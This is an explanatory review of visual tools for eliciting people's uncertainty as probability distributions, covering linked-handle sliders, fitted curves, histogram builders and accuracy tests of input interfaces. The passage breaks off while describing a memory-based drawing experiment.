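# Measuring uncertainty with an adjustable visual range, and when the result misrepresents what a person believes

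## What an adjustable range is supposed to measure

An adjustable visual range is an on-screen control that lets a person show how unsure they are about a quantity without having to state a probability. The person drags two handles apart, stretches an arc or an ellipse, or widens a curve. Software, or a researcher later, converts the result into a probability distribution and treats it as what the person believes. This is a form of elicitation, which is any procedure that gets a person to report a belief in a form someone can analyse.

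Suppose an online question asks a woman what percentage of residents in US assisted-living centres have Alzheimer's disease or another form of dementia. She types her best guess, 23%, and a slider with two handles appears around it. The instructions are to set the range to 0 to 100% if she is purely guessing, and otherwise to pull the handles in until the width matches how uncertain she feels. She stops at 15% and 33%. Text above the slider then describes her as thinking that the percentage is "almost certainly" between 15% and 33%. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues built this interface for an experiment with 4,800 people, reported in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (2020). Their software treated the range as the middle 95% of a smooth probability curve over all percentages from 0 to 100.

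The curve represents her belief distribution, which is how her confidence is spread over all the values the quantity might have. A credence is her degree of confidence in a single claim. For example, her curve implies a credence of about 22% that the true share is below 20%. A quantile is a value with a given portion of her belief below it. Half of her belief lies below the median, which is a little over 23% here, and a quarter lies below the lower quartile, which is about 20%. The software treats her two handles as the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

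Coverage is the probability that the true value lies inside a range, but the word is used in two senses. It can mean her own credence that the true value lies between 15% and 33%, which the software set at 95% without asking her. It can also mean an observed hit rate, the share of such ranges that contain the true value over many questions. A person is calibrated when the two agree, so that their 95% ranges contain the true value about 95 times in 100. Researchers often report overprecision, where people give ranges too narrow for their actual accuracy. Kim and colleagues later showed their participants the figure, 42%, which was well outside her range. That alone doesn't show she was overprecise, because someone with 95% credence in each range should miss one time in twenty. It also doesn't show whether the curve accurately represented what she thought.

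### Why researchers want the whole shape

A single best guess is ambiguous. Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, show that slightly different payment rules can lead people who want to maximise their earnings to report the mean, the median or the most likely value of their belief distribution. These values are the same when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak but differ when it is lopsided, in which case a researcher with only one number may not know which of them it is.

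The guess also doesn't show how firmly she holds it, which matters when new evidence arrives. Under the interpretation Kim and colleagues use, her curve carries as much information as having seen about 82 residents, 19 of them with dementia. If she then sees a survey of 158 residents in which 42% have dementia, her best guess should move to roughly 36% under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a prior belief with new data. Another person who also guessed 23%, but drew a range so wide that it was equivalent to seeing only ten residents, should end up near 41%. Kim and colleagues scored people by the distance between the belief they reported after seeing the data and the belief calculated for them with Bayes' rule, so an error in the recorded range would show up as an error in reasoning. If the software had made her curve too narrow, a sensible response to the survey would have looked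 like an overreaction.

Outside the laboratory, the distribution often substitutes for data that nobody can collect. Piccolotto, Öztank and colleagues, in *Towards Visualization-Supported Uncertainty Elicitation*, give the example of a wood company deciding whether to plant an unfamiliar tree species. The company can't wait three or four decades for test trees to mature, but it can ask for estimates from people who have grown similar trees elsewhere. It also needs to know how confident they are in those estimates.

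Many researchers prefer not to ask people for probabilities, though that is the obvious way to get a distribution. Most people cannot express what they know as probabilities, according to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for turning expert knowledge into the starting distribution of a statistical model. They will give numbers if asked, but may have thought about them only very superficially. An answer of 50% can mean an even chance or, as Piccolotto and colleagues note, "I don't know".

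High levels of confidence are a particular problem. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, suggests that people asked for a 95% interval just give a range they find very likely, and would give the same one if asked for 99%. He asked people on a training course to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow and to give an upper bound on the journey time. Some gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' first bounds averaged about 90 minutes, which fits his suggestion, though this was one small sample.

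Some researchers doubt that laypeople are this limited. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (Kim, Walls and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study that used the same dementia question, cites economic research that elicits probabilities from ordinary people. It also cites evidence that people often reason better about uncertainty in frequencies ("20 out of 100") than in probabilities.

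A person who sets a range by dragging handles doesn't have to state a probability, but the software has to assume one to turn the range into a curve. If the woman took "almost certainly" to mean 99%, the curve she had in mind is about a quarter narrower than the one the software recorded, even though both are based on the same endpoints.

### Where error can enter

Between the world and the recorded curve there are four steps, and something can go wrong at each.

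She has to form a belief from her information. She may once have visited a home where nobody seemed to have dementia, and the visit may come to mind more readily than anything she has read. O'Hagan describes the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge a thing more common when they can quickly recall instances of it. A belief she forms this way may be badly wrong, and a perfect slider would still record it accurately.

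A respondent has to turn her belief into a range that she intends to enter. She may round, or prefer a tidier range. O'Hagan suggests that experts may narrow their ranges because they feel some pressure to show expertise, or widen them because they fear the consequences of the true value falling outside. In these cases, the intended range already differs from the belief, even if the respondent enters it accurately.

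The person then has to enter the intended shape on the screen, and any difference between the two is an input error. A clumsy drag can cause one, but so can the control itself. On the slider that Kim and colleagues built in 2020, moving one handle also moves the other, so that the range always fits a permitted kind of curve around the typed guess. Suppose the woman thinks the share could be much higher than 23% but hardly lower, and wants a range from 15% to 45%. When she drags the upper handle to 45%, the lower one slides down to roughly 10%. She cannot enter the shape she has in mind without changing her best guess.

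Finally, software fits a curve to whatever peak and handle positions are on the screen. Piccolotto and colleagues point out that many distributions could fit the same set of answers. Kim and colleagues used a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions. With the woman's numbers, it gives less than one chance in a thousand that the share is above 42%. She never expressed a view on that. She accepted 33% as "almost certainly" the limit but didn't say how fast her confidence falls beyond it.

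In practice, the display also influences the person adjusting it. Piccolotto and colleagues describe a loop, with possible distortion at every step, in which a person moves the control, looks at the updated picture, compares it with what they think, and moves the control again. The feedback can help someone catch an input error. It can also lead them to stop once the picture looks good enough, or to change their mind about the quantity itself.

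### Three standards for judging a shape

Comparing the woman's curve with the true value is the natural test if someone plans to rely on her estimate, and over many questions it yields a calibration score. But it is a poor test of the slider because, as Piccolotto and colleagues note, bad calibration may come from the person as much as from the method. O'Hagan adds that the choice of questions can also cause it, since researchers may unconsciously pick quantities with interesting answers, which are often unexpected. Reasonable ranges would then miss the true value too often.

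Researchers can remove a participant's outside knowledge from the problem by supplying the information themselves. Mikkola and colleagues propose training participants on data from a known model and then checking how well an elicitation method recovers what the data support. This is a large gain because researchers then know the correct shape of the curve. But if a participant's curve is too wide, she may have entered her belief badly, or she may have learned or remembered the data badly and entered her belief accurately.

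The remaining comparison is with the same person's other reports or choices. If the woman, asked directly, says there is a 40% chance that the share is below 20%, but her curve implies 22%, at least one of them misrepresents her belief, whatever the true share is. Only this comparison directly tests for misrepresentation, because a curve can fail the other two and still accurately represent a mistaken belief.

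The other report may be the wrong one. Her 40% is a stated probability, with all the weaknesses that made a drawn range attractive. A bet doesn't require her to state a number, but her choice also depends on her attitude to risk. Asking whether the curve looks right to her doesn't solve the problem either, since Mikkola and colleagues warn that such feedback may suffer from the biases that distorted the curve. *Elicitation from different perspectives*, a 2022 blog post by a researcher who had worked for several years on graphical elicitation, adds that methods that elicit different information are hard to compare through the distributions they imply.

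Mikkola and colleagues distinguish validity, meaning whether the procedure captures the person's true belief, from reliability and responsiveness. A reliable procedure gives the same result when repeated, and a responsive one gives a different result when the belief changes. A slider could do both and still make everyone's curve a third too narrow. Both properties are easier to check than validity, which the researchers think may be the hardest to assess. They would like to compare results against a trusted reference method. One candidate they suggest has people accept or reject a long run of proposed examples until the accepted ones trace out their belief, but they leave the question of what the reference method should be to future research.

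### Is there a belief waiting for the slider?

Talk of capturing a belief assumes that she had one before the question appeared. Much of the statistical work takes this for granted, at least as a modelling device. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, treats an expert's report about how plausible a value is as

*z* = *p*(*x*)(1 + *σξ*),

where *p*(*x*) is the height of the expert's true curve at the value *x*, *ξ* is random noise that averages zero, and *σ* measures how unreliable the expert is. The attraction of the model is that it puts a price on unreliability. For the families of curves Pitcan considers, such reports improve the estimate until the typical error reaches roughly 60% of the true height. Mikkola and colleagues describe a wider group of methods built on the same idea, in which the analyst treats the answers as noisy evidence and infers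 the belief behind them. The older and still dominant practice is to fit a convenient curve to the answers, with no account of how the person arrived at them.

People act on their uncertainty without anyone asking about it, for instance when they leave early for an airport. This suggests that a stable belief guides their behaviour.

Piccolotto and colleagues take the opposite view, that experts construct probability distributions when someone asks rather than keeping them "on some mental shelf". *Elicitation from different perspectives* concludes that it is therefore difficult to know whether the answer matches what the person believed beforehand. An experiment by O'Hagan gives this some support. He asked people on his courses for the probability that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales at the 2011 census, and for the probability that more than 2 million did. About 90 people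 answered in each order. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. The same pattern appeared when the ten courses were considered separately, with one reversal.

The participants were not a random sample, but the consistency is hard to dismiss. It shows that the question affects the answer. Someone who thinks beliefs are stable can reply that the first number shifted only what people reported, not what they believed, and the experiment can't rule that out.

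Kim and colleagues (2019) took a position in between, proposing that people do hold a distribution but answer from a handful of samples drawn from it. Their first study asked 50 participants about mental health among women in the technology industry. They measured how far each person's updated belief lay from the one Bayes' rule prescribed, with zero meaning identical. The average distance was 3.31 for individuals but only 0.11 once they pooled everyone's answers. Sampling would produce this pattern, but ordinary reporting noise would also tend to cancel in a pool, so the result does little to separate the sampling account from the simpler account of a stable belief plus noise. The pooled agreement also did not hold up when participants saw data from a very large survey.

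These views have different implications when two methods disagree, as Hu and Simmons (2024) show they can in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*. Suppose the woman draws 15% to 33% on the slider and, an hour later, uses another tool to produce a shape that stretches to 50%. If she holds a stable distribution, at least one of the two is wrong. Repeated attempts with each tool should average out her random slips, and any gap that remains is a bias in one tool or both. The order of the tools shouldn't matter much, unless the first answer influences the second. The shape that better matches her belief should also better predict what she does, such as which bets she accepts.

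If she forms the belief only when asked, both shapes may accurately record what she thought at the time. The gap between them should then change with the wording, the ends of the axis and which tool she used first, and there is no single belief for the average of repeated answers to converge on. Agreement is also harder to interpret, because she may be reproducing her first range from memory. On the sampling account, her answers should vary even when she uses the same tool twice, and their average should stabilize over many attempts.

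Even if people construct a belief only when asked for it, as the construction view holds, a slider can still misrepresent that belief. A woman who made up her mind ten seconds ago can see the lower handle slide to 10% when she wanted 15%, and the fitted curve can assign odds that she would reject on sight. But under the construction view, we can no longer assume that a different tool, or the same one a day earlier, would have measured the same belief.

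## How the tools turn a range into a probability distribution

A drawn range consists of two numbers, whereas a belief distribution has a height at every value the quantity might take. To convert the range into a distribution, software has to assume a family of curves and a coverage level, which is the probability that the quantity falls inside the range. Some tools collect more information from the person, so they need to assume less.

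### A normal curve from two endpoints

The arithmetic is simplest for the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, which needs only a centre and a standard deviation (a measure of spread). Suppose a man sets a range from 10 to 30. The software puts the centre at the midpoint, 20, and calculates

*σ* = *w* / *z*.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, *w* is half the width of the range, and *z* is the number of standard deviations the range must extend on each side of a normal curve's centre to enclose the assumed coverage. *z* is about 0.67 for 50% coverage, 1.28 for 80% and 1.96 for 95%. Since *w* is 10, the same two handle positions give a standard deviation of about 14.8, 7.8 or 5.1, depending on the coverage assumed.

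The choice of coverage matters a lot in the tails. For the same range, the man's credence that the value is above 40 comes out at 9% if the software assumes 50% coverage, 0.5% if it assumes 80%, and roughly 1 in 23,000 if it assumes 95%. Some experimenters ask people directly what coverage they have in mind.

One way to avoid guessing is to put the coverage in the question. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes an interview in which a facilitator asks an expert for two quantiles of her belief about an average. Each answer gives an equation,

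*m* + *σ*Φ⁻¹(*α*) = *q*,

where *m* is the centre of her curve, *q* is the value she names for quantile *α*, and Φ⁻¹(*α*) is that quantile's distance from the centre in standard deviations. Two answers are enough to solve for *m* and *σ*. If 10 and 30 are her 5% and 95% quantiles, the standard deviation is 6.1. If they are the points that divide her belief into thirds, which some statisticians recommend asking for, it is 23.2. Calibration tends to get worse as the quantiles get more extreme, but the experts in this work found moderate quantiles harder to judge, so the interview used 5% and 95%. The expert then saw the fitted curve and could change her answers.

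People can also choose their own coverage and report it. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management, participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence in the interval. The researchers then converted every interval to 80% by multiplying each bound's distance from the best estimate by 80 and dividing by the stated confidence. Someone who is 50% confident in 10 to 30, with a best estimate of 20, gets 4 to 36. Scaling by a normal curve instead would give 1 to 39. The researchers' method is exact for a flat distribution, so they were still assuming something about shape even though participants had supplied the probability.

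### Linked handles and the beta distribution

A normal curve is awkward for percentages because it runs past 0 and 100. For the dementia question, Kim and colleagues used the beta distribution, which stays inside those limits. Its two parameters are

*α* = *m*(*k* − 2) + 1 and *β* = (1 − *m*)(*k* − 2) + 1,

where *m* is now the mode, the highest point of the curve, and *k* is the concentration, which is larger for narrower curves. One can think of *k* − 2 as a number of imaginary observations. In an example from the paper, a user guesses that 10% of residents have dementia and is about as sure as someone who has seen ten residents, one of whom had it. So *m* is 0.1 and *k* is 12, which makes *α* = 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2 and *β* = 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

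When the user drags the upper handle, the software calculates the *k* that puts the curve's 97.5% quantile at the handle, then moves the lower handle to the 2.5% quantile of the same curve. For the woman's original range, *k* is about 84. When she drags the upper handle to 45%, *k* drops to about 22, as if she had seen 20 residents instead of 82, although she only meant to say that the share might be high.

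After she types her guess, the two handles together have only one degree of freedom. She can't choose the skew (how lopsided the curve is), because the formulas fix it once *m* and *k* are set. At *m* = 0.5 the two parameters are equal, so the curve is symmetric however she moves the handles. A person whose best guess is 50%, and who thinks 25% is possible but 65% is not, can't enter that belief.

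The linked handles also remove a useful check. Piccolotto and colleagues cite a recommendation to elicit more points than are needed to fit the curve, so that a badly chosen distribution family shows up as a poor fit. A best guess and two independent endpoints would provide three numbers, one more than a beta distribution needs. With linked handles, the third number is determined by the other two, so it provides no independent check.

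A smaller problem is that the instructions describe the handles as the limits of what is possible, while the fitting uses them as quantiles. The instructions prescribe a range of 0 to 100% for a pure guess, which corresponds to the flat curve, where *k* is 2 and the typed guess drops out of the formulas. But the middle 95% of a flat curve runs from 2.5% to 97.5%, and no beta distribution has a 95% interval of exactly 0 to 100%. The difference hardly matters for a pure guess, but it matters more if people also set narrower ranges as the limits of what is possible.

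### Adding handles

Greis, Schuff and colleagues (2017), in *Input Controls for Entering Uncertain Data*, designed sliders for ordinary apps, in which people often have to guess things like the weight of a meal. The group, based in Stuttgart, built four:

- The fixed range slider has a bar of constant width. The user can only move it along the scale.
- The flexible range slider lets the user drag both ends of the bar, which sets the spread.
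- The flexible range best estimate slider has a third handle for the most likely value. Moving it off-centre makes the curve lopsided.
- The advanced version adds two more handles, for the values at which the curve is half as high as its peak. These change the kurtosis, which is roughly how much of the spread comes from the tails.

The third of these, unlike the dementia slider, lets a person say that the value could be much higher than the best guess but not much lower. The user still doesn't choose the family of curves, which the app's developer picks from a menu of triangular, normal, semicircular and Laplace (a sharp peak with long tails). If the curve runs from 10 to 30, the ends of the bar, and peaks at 20, a triangle puts 75% of the probability between 15 and 25, while a semicircle puts 61% there. All the shapes have a single peak, and the software cuts off their tails.

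More handles made the tool harder to use. Thirty people tried the controls in a laboratory and rated the advanced slider 48 out of 100 for usability. The other three controls, and an ordinary slider included for comparison, scored between 65 and 73. In a separate survey, one participant objected that the curve drawn above the fixed range slider "includes all kinds of assumptions on the shape" that the input doesn't support. That objection seems right, and it also applies, to a lesser degree, to the other three range controls.

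### Setting the spread directly

Some tools have no endpoints. In the second experiment of *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, 48 university students answered questions whose answers ranged from hundreds to millions. Each student entered the answer they thought most likely by picking a unit from a menu and typing a number. For 370, they could pick hundreds and type 3.7. A bell curve then appeared above a ruler, and students were told to use a slider to make the curve narrower the more certain they were.

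The software records the centre and standard deviation of the curve on the screen, so it doesn't have to assume a coverage level. But the student has to judge by eye what range the curve's width represents. A normal curve falls to half its peak height about 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, and seems to touch the axis at about 3. A student who wants to show "10 to 30" could line up either pair of points with those values. Matching the half-height points gives a standard deviation of 8.5, and matching the points where the curve seems to end gives 3.3, so the recorded uncertainty depends on how the student reads the curve.

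The bell curve is also symmetric, which makes it a poor fit for this kind of question. Suppose a student thinks 370 is the most likely number of vehicles but that she could be out by a factor of three either way, giving a plausible range of 123 to 1,110. If she widens the curve until its 97.5% quantile reaches 1,110, it also gives a 16% chance that the number of vehicles is negative. If she instead sets the 2.5% quantile to 123, the 97.5% quantile is only about 617. A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, would have solved this, but participants in a pilot struggled to understand it.

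Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, used two sliders to select a beta distribution. Participants saw a few balls drawn from an urn and reported their belief about the percentage of red balls in it. The first slider set the percentage they expected. The second answered the question "What is your uncertainty level about this percentage?" and controlled the standard deviation. With the mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* written as fractions, the conversion is

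*n* = *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*s*² − 1, *α* = *μn*, *β* = (1 − *μ*)*n*.

An example screen in the paper, after two red draws, has a mean of 56% and a standard deviation of 18.47 percentage points, so *n* is about 6.2, *α* about 3.5 and *β* about 2.7. On the next screen, after five more draws, the mean is 51% and the standard deviation is 7.44 points, so *n* is about 44. Under Bayes' rule, five draws should add five to *n*, but here they add 38. A real participant who did this might be inferring far too much from five balls, or might have no feel for what a standard deviation of 7 points looks like, and the curve would be the same in both cases.

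Because the formula squares *s*, a small error with the second slider causes a proportionally larger error in *n*. Making the curve a tenth narrower, for example, raises *n* by about a quarter. Gonzalez-Fernandez added artificial noise to the reported spreads to check whether the conclusions still held.

Piccolotto and colleagues use the term "structural approach" for methods in which people set a curve's parameters themselves. They cite a textbook's view that this approach is unpromising because people aren't very good at judging means or variances. The defence of the two-slider tool is that participants judge a picture instead. They watched a five-minute video on how to read the graph and were instructed to solve the task graphically. This defence is reasonable if people can recognise their own belief when they see it drawn, but that assumption is close to what the tool is supposed to establish.

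The central number also means different things in different tools. Kim and colleagues treat the typed guess as the mode, while Gonzalez-Fernandez treats the first slider as the mean. For the curve with *α* = 2 and *β* = 10, the mode is 10% and the mean is 17%. People may not know which one a tool requires. Three participants in the survey by Greis and colleagues were unsure whether to enter the mean, the median or the mode, and the researchers reworded the question for their laboratory study.

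### A line and a cone for correlations

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Few people have an intuitive sense of it, so Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, let users draw it. The user first tilts a red line to show the most likely relationship, for instance between the weight and price of diamonds, and then widens a fan of grey lines around it to cover what the instructions call "plausible alternatives".

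The grey lines are random draws from a normal distribution centred on the red line and cut off at −1 and 1. The software stores the correlation for the red line and for the two edges of the cone. Karduni and colleagues later needed a full distribution to calculate how people should respond to new data, so they used a normal curve with the same cut-offs.

The cut-offs can introduce skew that the user didn't ask for. If the red line is at 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.3, about a quarter of the uncut normal curve lies above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Once the software removes that part, the curve still peaks at 0.8 but its mean is about 0.67, which is too low if the user meant 0.8 as her average. But when the red line is at 0, the curve is symmetric, even if she thinks a negative relationship is much less plausible than a positive one.

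### What the range leaves out

Even if everyone understood that a range should contain 95% of their belief, with 2.5% on each side, very different beliefs would still produce the same range. All four beliefs in this table give a range of 10 to 30.

| Belief | Credence that the value is between 15 and 25 | Credence that it is above 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve centred on 20 | 67% | 0.004% |
| Flat from 9.5 to 30.5 | 48% | 0% |
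| Two equal, narrow peaks at 12 and 28 | under 1% | practically 0% |
| Bell curve with heavy tails (Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom) | 79% | 0.4% |

A belief can easily have two peaks. A woman might know that an official figure is about 12 if it counts only diagnosed patients and about 28 if it counts everyone with symptoms, but not know which definition the question uses. If she draws a range from 10 to 30, software that fits a normal curve will record her as 67% confident in values she has almost ruled out. A handle for the best guess doesn't help, because she has two best guesses. If she compromises on 20, the recorded curve will look tidier but peak at a value she thinks is very unlikely.

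The conversion can also lose information about the tails. The heavy-tailed belief gives values above 40 about 90 times as much probability as the normal curve does, though the two look fairly similar on a small screen. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a central estimate, but the upper tail could be the most important part of the distribution for someone deciding how high to build a flood barrier. The person who drew the range never said anything about that tail.

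One remedy is to ask people which shape fits their belief. In the method from *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019), participants give low, median and high values, then see a wide and a narrow distribution for a typical set of values. The suggested wording directs them to the narrow one if they chose the extremes "just to cover all the bases", and to the wide one if they think an extreme value is just as likely as the median. Those who pick the wide one then get a slider that moves more of the probability towards the middle. For example, suppose the three values are 10, 20 and 30, the wide distribution is flat and the narrow one is a triangle. The probability that the value is above 25 is then 25% under the flat distribution and 12.5% under the triangle.

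### Recording the shape itself

With the Distribution Builder, the person makes a histogram, so the tool doesn't need a family of curves. The screen divides the possible values into bins, and the person places a fixed number of markers, often 100, in them. The credence in a bin is its share of the markers. The woman with two peaks can now put half her markers around 12 and half around 28. Bin sliders give each bin its own slider, and the bin's credence is that slider's setting divided by the sum of all the settings. With Click-and-Drag, the person draws the bars with a mouse.

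These tools also have limits. With 100 markers, the smallest nonzero credence is 1%, so someone with the heavy-tailed belief in the table has to assign values above 40 either no probability or more than twice what she thinks is right. The researcher chooses where the bins begin and end, and has to assume something about how belief is spread within each bin. Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2026) note in *PriorWeaver* that two established elicitation packages, SHELF and MATCH, can take a histogram as input and fit a distribution to it. If the fitted family allows only one peak, the woman's second peak disappears. Hu and Simmons found that tools that accept any shape can also disagree with one another.

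Another group of methods has people judge examples. Karduni and colleagues compared their cone with one of these, in which participants saw two lines representing different correlations and picked the one they thought more likely to be true. In the next round, the chosen line was paired with a new one selected at random from around it, and this continued for 100 rounds. The researchers treated the sequence of chosen lines as a sample from the person's belief distribution, and took its mean and the interval between its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

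The method tacitly assumes that people choose in proportion to their belief, rather than assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Someone who finds one line three times as plausible as another should pick it about three times in four. If she always picks the more plausible line, the chain moves towards her best guess and stays there, and the recorded distribution is too narrow.

Xiao and colleagues describe an earlier method in which people repeatedly choose the most plausible histogram from a set of simulated samples, and software infers a distribution from their choices. This method works only for models with a single variable. In their own tool, PriorWeaver, analysts build an entire imaginary dataset. For example, an analyst who thinks that people in their forties earn between $40,000 and $60,000 uses linked charts of age, education and income to add imaginary people who fit that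 description. The software then fits a statistical model to the dataset and refits it to many random resamples of the imaginary people, a technique called bootstrapping. The width of the distribution depends on how much the results vary across the resamples.

This is attractive because analysts know more about incomes than about regression coefficients. But the width of the distribution from an ordinary bootstrap also depends on the number of rows. With the same pattern in the data, 200 imaginary people give a distribution about half as wide as 50 do. Unless the software controls for this, an analyst could appear twice as certain just by entering more people.

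Pitcan has the person supply example values along with a plausibility for each one. The software picks the curve that minimises

Σ (*p*(*xᵢ*) − *zᵢ*)²,

where *p*(*xᵢ*) is the curve's height at example *xᵢ* and *zᵢ* is the plausibility the person reported. Pitcan shows that the software can also estimate the scale on which the person is reporting, so relative judgements are enough. Suppose a man rates 20 as the most plausible value, and 14 and 26 as half as plausible. The normal curve that passes through those ratings has a standard deviation of 5.1, the same as for a range of 10 to 30 with 95% coverage, and nobody had to choose a coverage level to get it.

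In Pitcan's simulations with normal curves, spreading the examples evenly over two standard deviations on each side of the centre cut the mean squared error by about a third compared with drawing them at random from the belief. Spreading them over three standard deviations brought no gain, because the outermost examples carry little information.

### Which tools avoid numbers and probabilities

With some of these tools, a person can tilt the red line, widen the cone, or choose between two lines a hundred times without typing or reading a number. The dementia slider, however, shows percentages throughout and replaces only the 95% with the words "almost certainly".

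Whether a tool avoids probabilities depends on what counts as entering one. Xiao and colleagues sort elicitation tools by whether people enter probabilities or samples, and they count a mean or a variance as a probability input. By that standard, the students who widened the bell curve were entering probabilities, though they only typed a best guess and moved a slider. The standard seems strict but fair, because a bell curve describes probabilities whether or not the person moving the slider thinks of it that way. The same is true of the curves above the Stuttgart sliders. In the Distribution Builder, people enter probabilities fairly openly, as counts out of 100.

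The coverage level is usually the last probability still needed. In the clinical trial interview, the question includes it. Participants in the IDEA study state it themselves, and the software supplies it for the dementia slider. The cone is similar to the slider because "plausible alternatives" doesn't specify a percentage, but Karduni and colleagues checked the cone's width against the 95% intervals from the hundred choices.

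ELI, an older program, hides probability more than any of these. Van Lenthe (1993), in *A blueprint of ELI*, first considered showing people several distributions and having them pick one, but worried that this still required them to understand probability distributions. ELI instead displays a curve showing how many points the user would win or lose for each possible true value. The user adjusts the curve until she likes the possible wins and losses. The program calculates the curve from a beta distribution, and the points for a true value *t* are the natural logarithm of the distribution's height at *t*. With *α* = 16 and *β* = 11, for example, she would win 1.3 points if the true share were 55% and lose 3.2 if it were 85%.

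This logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule, so a person who wants the highest expected score does best by choosing the curve that matches her belief. To do that, she has to weigh the points at each value by how likely she thinks that value is, so she is still using probabilities even though she never sees one. She also has to aim for the highest average score rather than try to avoid a bad one. Van Lenthe recognised that people might choose flatter curves just to avoid negative scores, in which case the program would record caution about losing points as uncertainty about the quantity.

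## Tests in which the correct shape is known

A tool can record a belief accurately only if people can use it to draw the shape they want. To test whether they can, researchers choose the shape. They either leave it on the screen for people to copy, or show people a sample of numbers and ask them to draw the sample's shape from memory.

### Copying a visible shape

Someone who copies a visible shape doesn't have to form a belief or remember anything, so any difference between the copy and the original is an input error, whether it comes from the tool or from haste or boredom.

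Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, gave this task to 372 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker used one of four tools to reproduce 24 histograms and could earn up to 20 cents per histogram, depending on accuracy. In Click-and-Drag, which the researchers designed themselves, users click to place points, and the software joins the points with straight lines and sets the bars to match. In the second tool, users adjust a slider for each bin, and in the third they type a number for each bin. The fourth tool, Distribution, imitates the one on the forecasting website Metaculus. Users start with a wide bell curve and move, widen or skew it with three handles, which makes this tool the closest of the four to a drawn range.

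The targets had four shapes: symmetric, skewed, two-peaked, and an irregular one that the researchers made by adding random noise. Each shape came in versions with 7, 15 and 30 bins. Workers had 45 seconds for each of the first twelve targets, then 15 seconds for each of their mirror images. The score was

accuracy = 100 × (1 − Σ|*pᵢ* − *tᵢ*|),

where *pᵢ* is the probability the worker put in bin *i* and *tᵢ* is the probability the target has there. A blank screen scores 0. If both sets of probabilities add up to 1, half of the sum is the share of probability in the wrong bins, so a score of 60 means that the worker misplaced 20% of it. The average scores were:

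| | Click-and-Drag | Bin sliders | Text | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screens | 61 | 49 | 43 | 47 |
| 45 seconds | 66 | 60 | 52 | 49 |
| 15 seconds | 55 | 39 | 33 | 46 |
| 7 bins | 69 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 15 bins | 62 | 52 | 43 | 46 |
| 30 bins | 52 | 26 | 20 | 48 |
| Symmetric | 70 | 45 | 41 | 60 |
| Skewed | 68 | 48 | 41 | 56 |
| Two peaks | 54 | 50 | 43 | 37 |
| Irregular | 50 | 52 | 46 | 35 |

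Click-and-Drag was the most accurate overall, but its lead over the bin sliders depended on having many bins and little time. With seven bins, the sliders did just as well. With 30 bins and 15 seconds, slider users had half a second for each bin, so a low score is weak evidence that they misunderstood the tool. Click-and-Drag was also faster. Five seconds into the 15-second screens, its users had scored about 20, while people using bin sliders or text boxes had scored about 3. Most of these differences probably don't matter to a researcher who plans to use seven bins and no time limit.

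The scores for Distribution hardly changed with the time limit or the number of bins, because each handle reshapes all the bars at once. They depended much more on the target. No setting of the three handles produces two peaks, so extra time doesn't help with a two-peaked target. The woman in the previous section who thinks the answer is about 12 or about 28 would have the same problem.

Many workers also stopped trying. Crosetto and de Haan counted a screen as skipped if the worker barely touched the tool and gained less than 5 points over the starting score. On average, workers skipped 1.0 of the 24 screens with Click-and-Drag, 1.5 with bin sliders, 4.1 with text and 11.4 with Distribution. Crosetto and de Haan blame frustration with the handles and the money workers could earn by leaving the starting curve as it was. The targets may also have contributed, since half were two-peaked or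 irregular and workers using Distribution had little to gain by trying to match them.

The average for Distribution therefore partly reflects how willing people were to use it. Only two of its 95 users skipped three screens or fewer. They averaged 67, but two people are too few to show how well the tool works when people use it carefully. Workers who met the same standard with the other tools averaged 62 for Click-and-Drag, 53 for text and 51 for bin sliders. Text overtakes the sliders here, but this comparison excludes nearly half of the text users, and the rest were probably more diligent than average.

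Workers made sizeable errors on even the easiest targets. Their average accuracy on a single screen never went much above 80, which means they misplaced about a tenth of the probability in a shape they could see. Crosetto and de Haan think this was good for their pool of workers. A laboratory sample might do better, and so might a tool they didn't test, such as the Distribution Builder. But input errors this large are a reason to be cautious about any online study that finds a similar gap between what people draw and what they ought to believe.

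Copying also leaves out a step that matters for drawn ranges, which is deciding what "almost certainly" means or how much of the curve should lie between two handles. Workers didn't have to do this because they could compare two sets of bars directly. *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions* (2023) uses a design closer to the bell-curve sliders. Members of the public see a chart of some data and adjust the centre and width of a normal curve laid over it until they think it fits. The data have a known standard deviation, so a tendency to make curves too wide or too narrow would be visible. However, that tendency could come from either the control or misreading the chart, and a person reporting her own belief has no chart to match the curve to.

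### Drawing or stating what one has seen

When people have to remember a sample, their errors can come from memory as well as from the tool. Researchers can still compare tools by showing everyone the same numbers and assigning the tools at random. Memory should then be about equally good in each group, so a difference in accuracy should come from the tool people used to answer.

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) used this design to compare drawing with stating numbers. They asked 619 people online to imagine a very large bag of ping-pong balls, each with a value from 1 to 10. Participants then saw 100 values, each for 0.6 seconds. The values followed one of six distributions, including a flat one and one concentrated at the top of the scale. Participants then predicted what another 100 balls from the same bag would look like.

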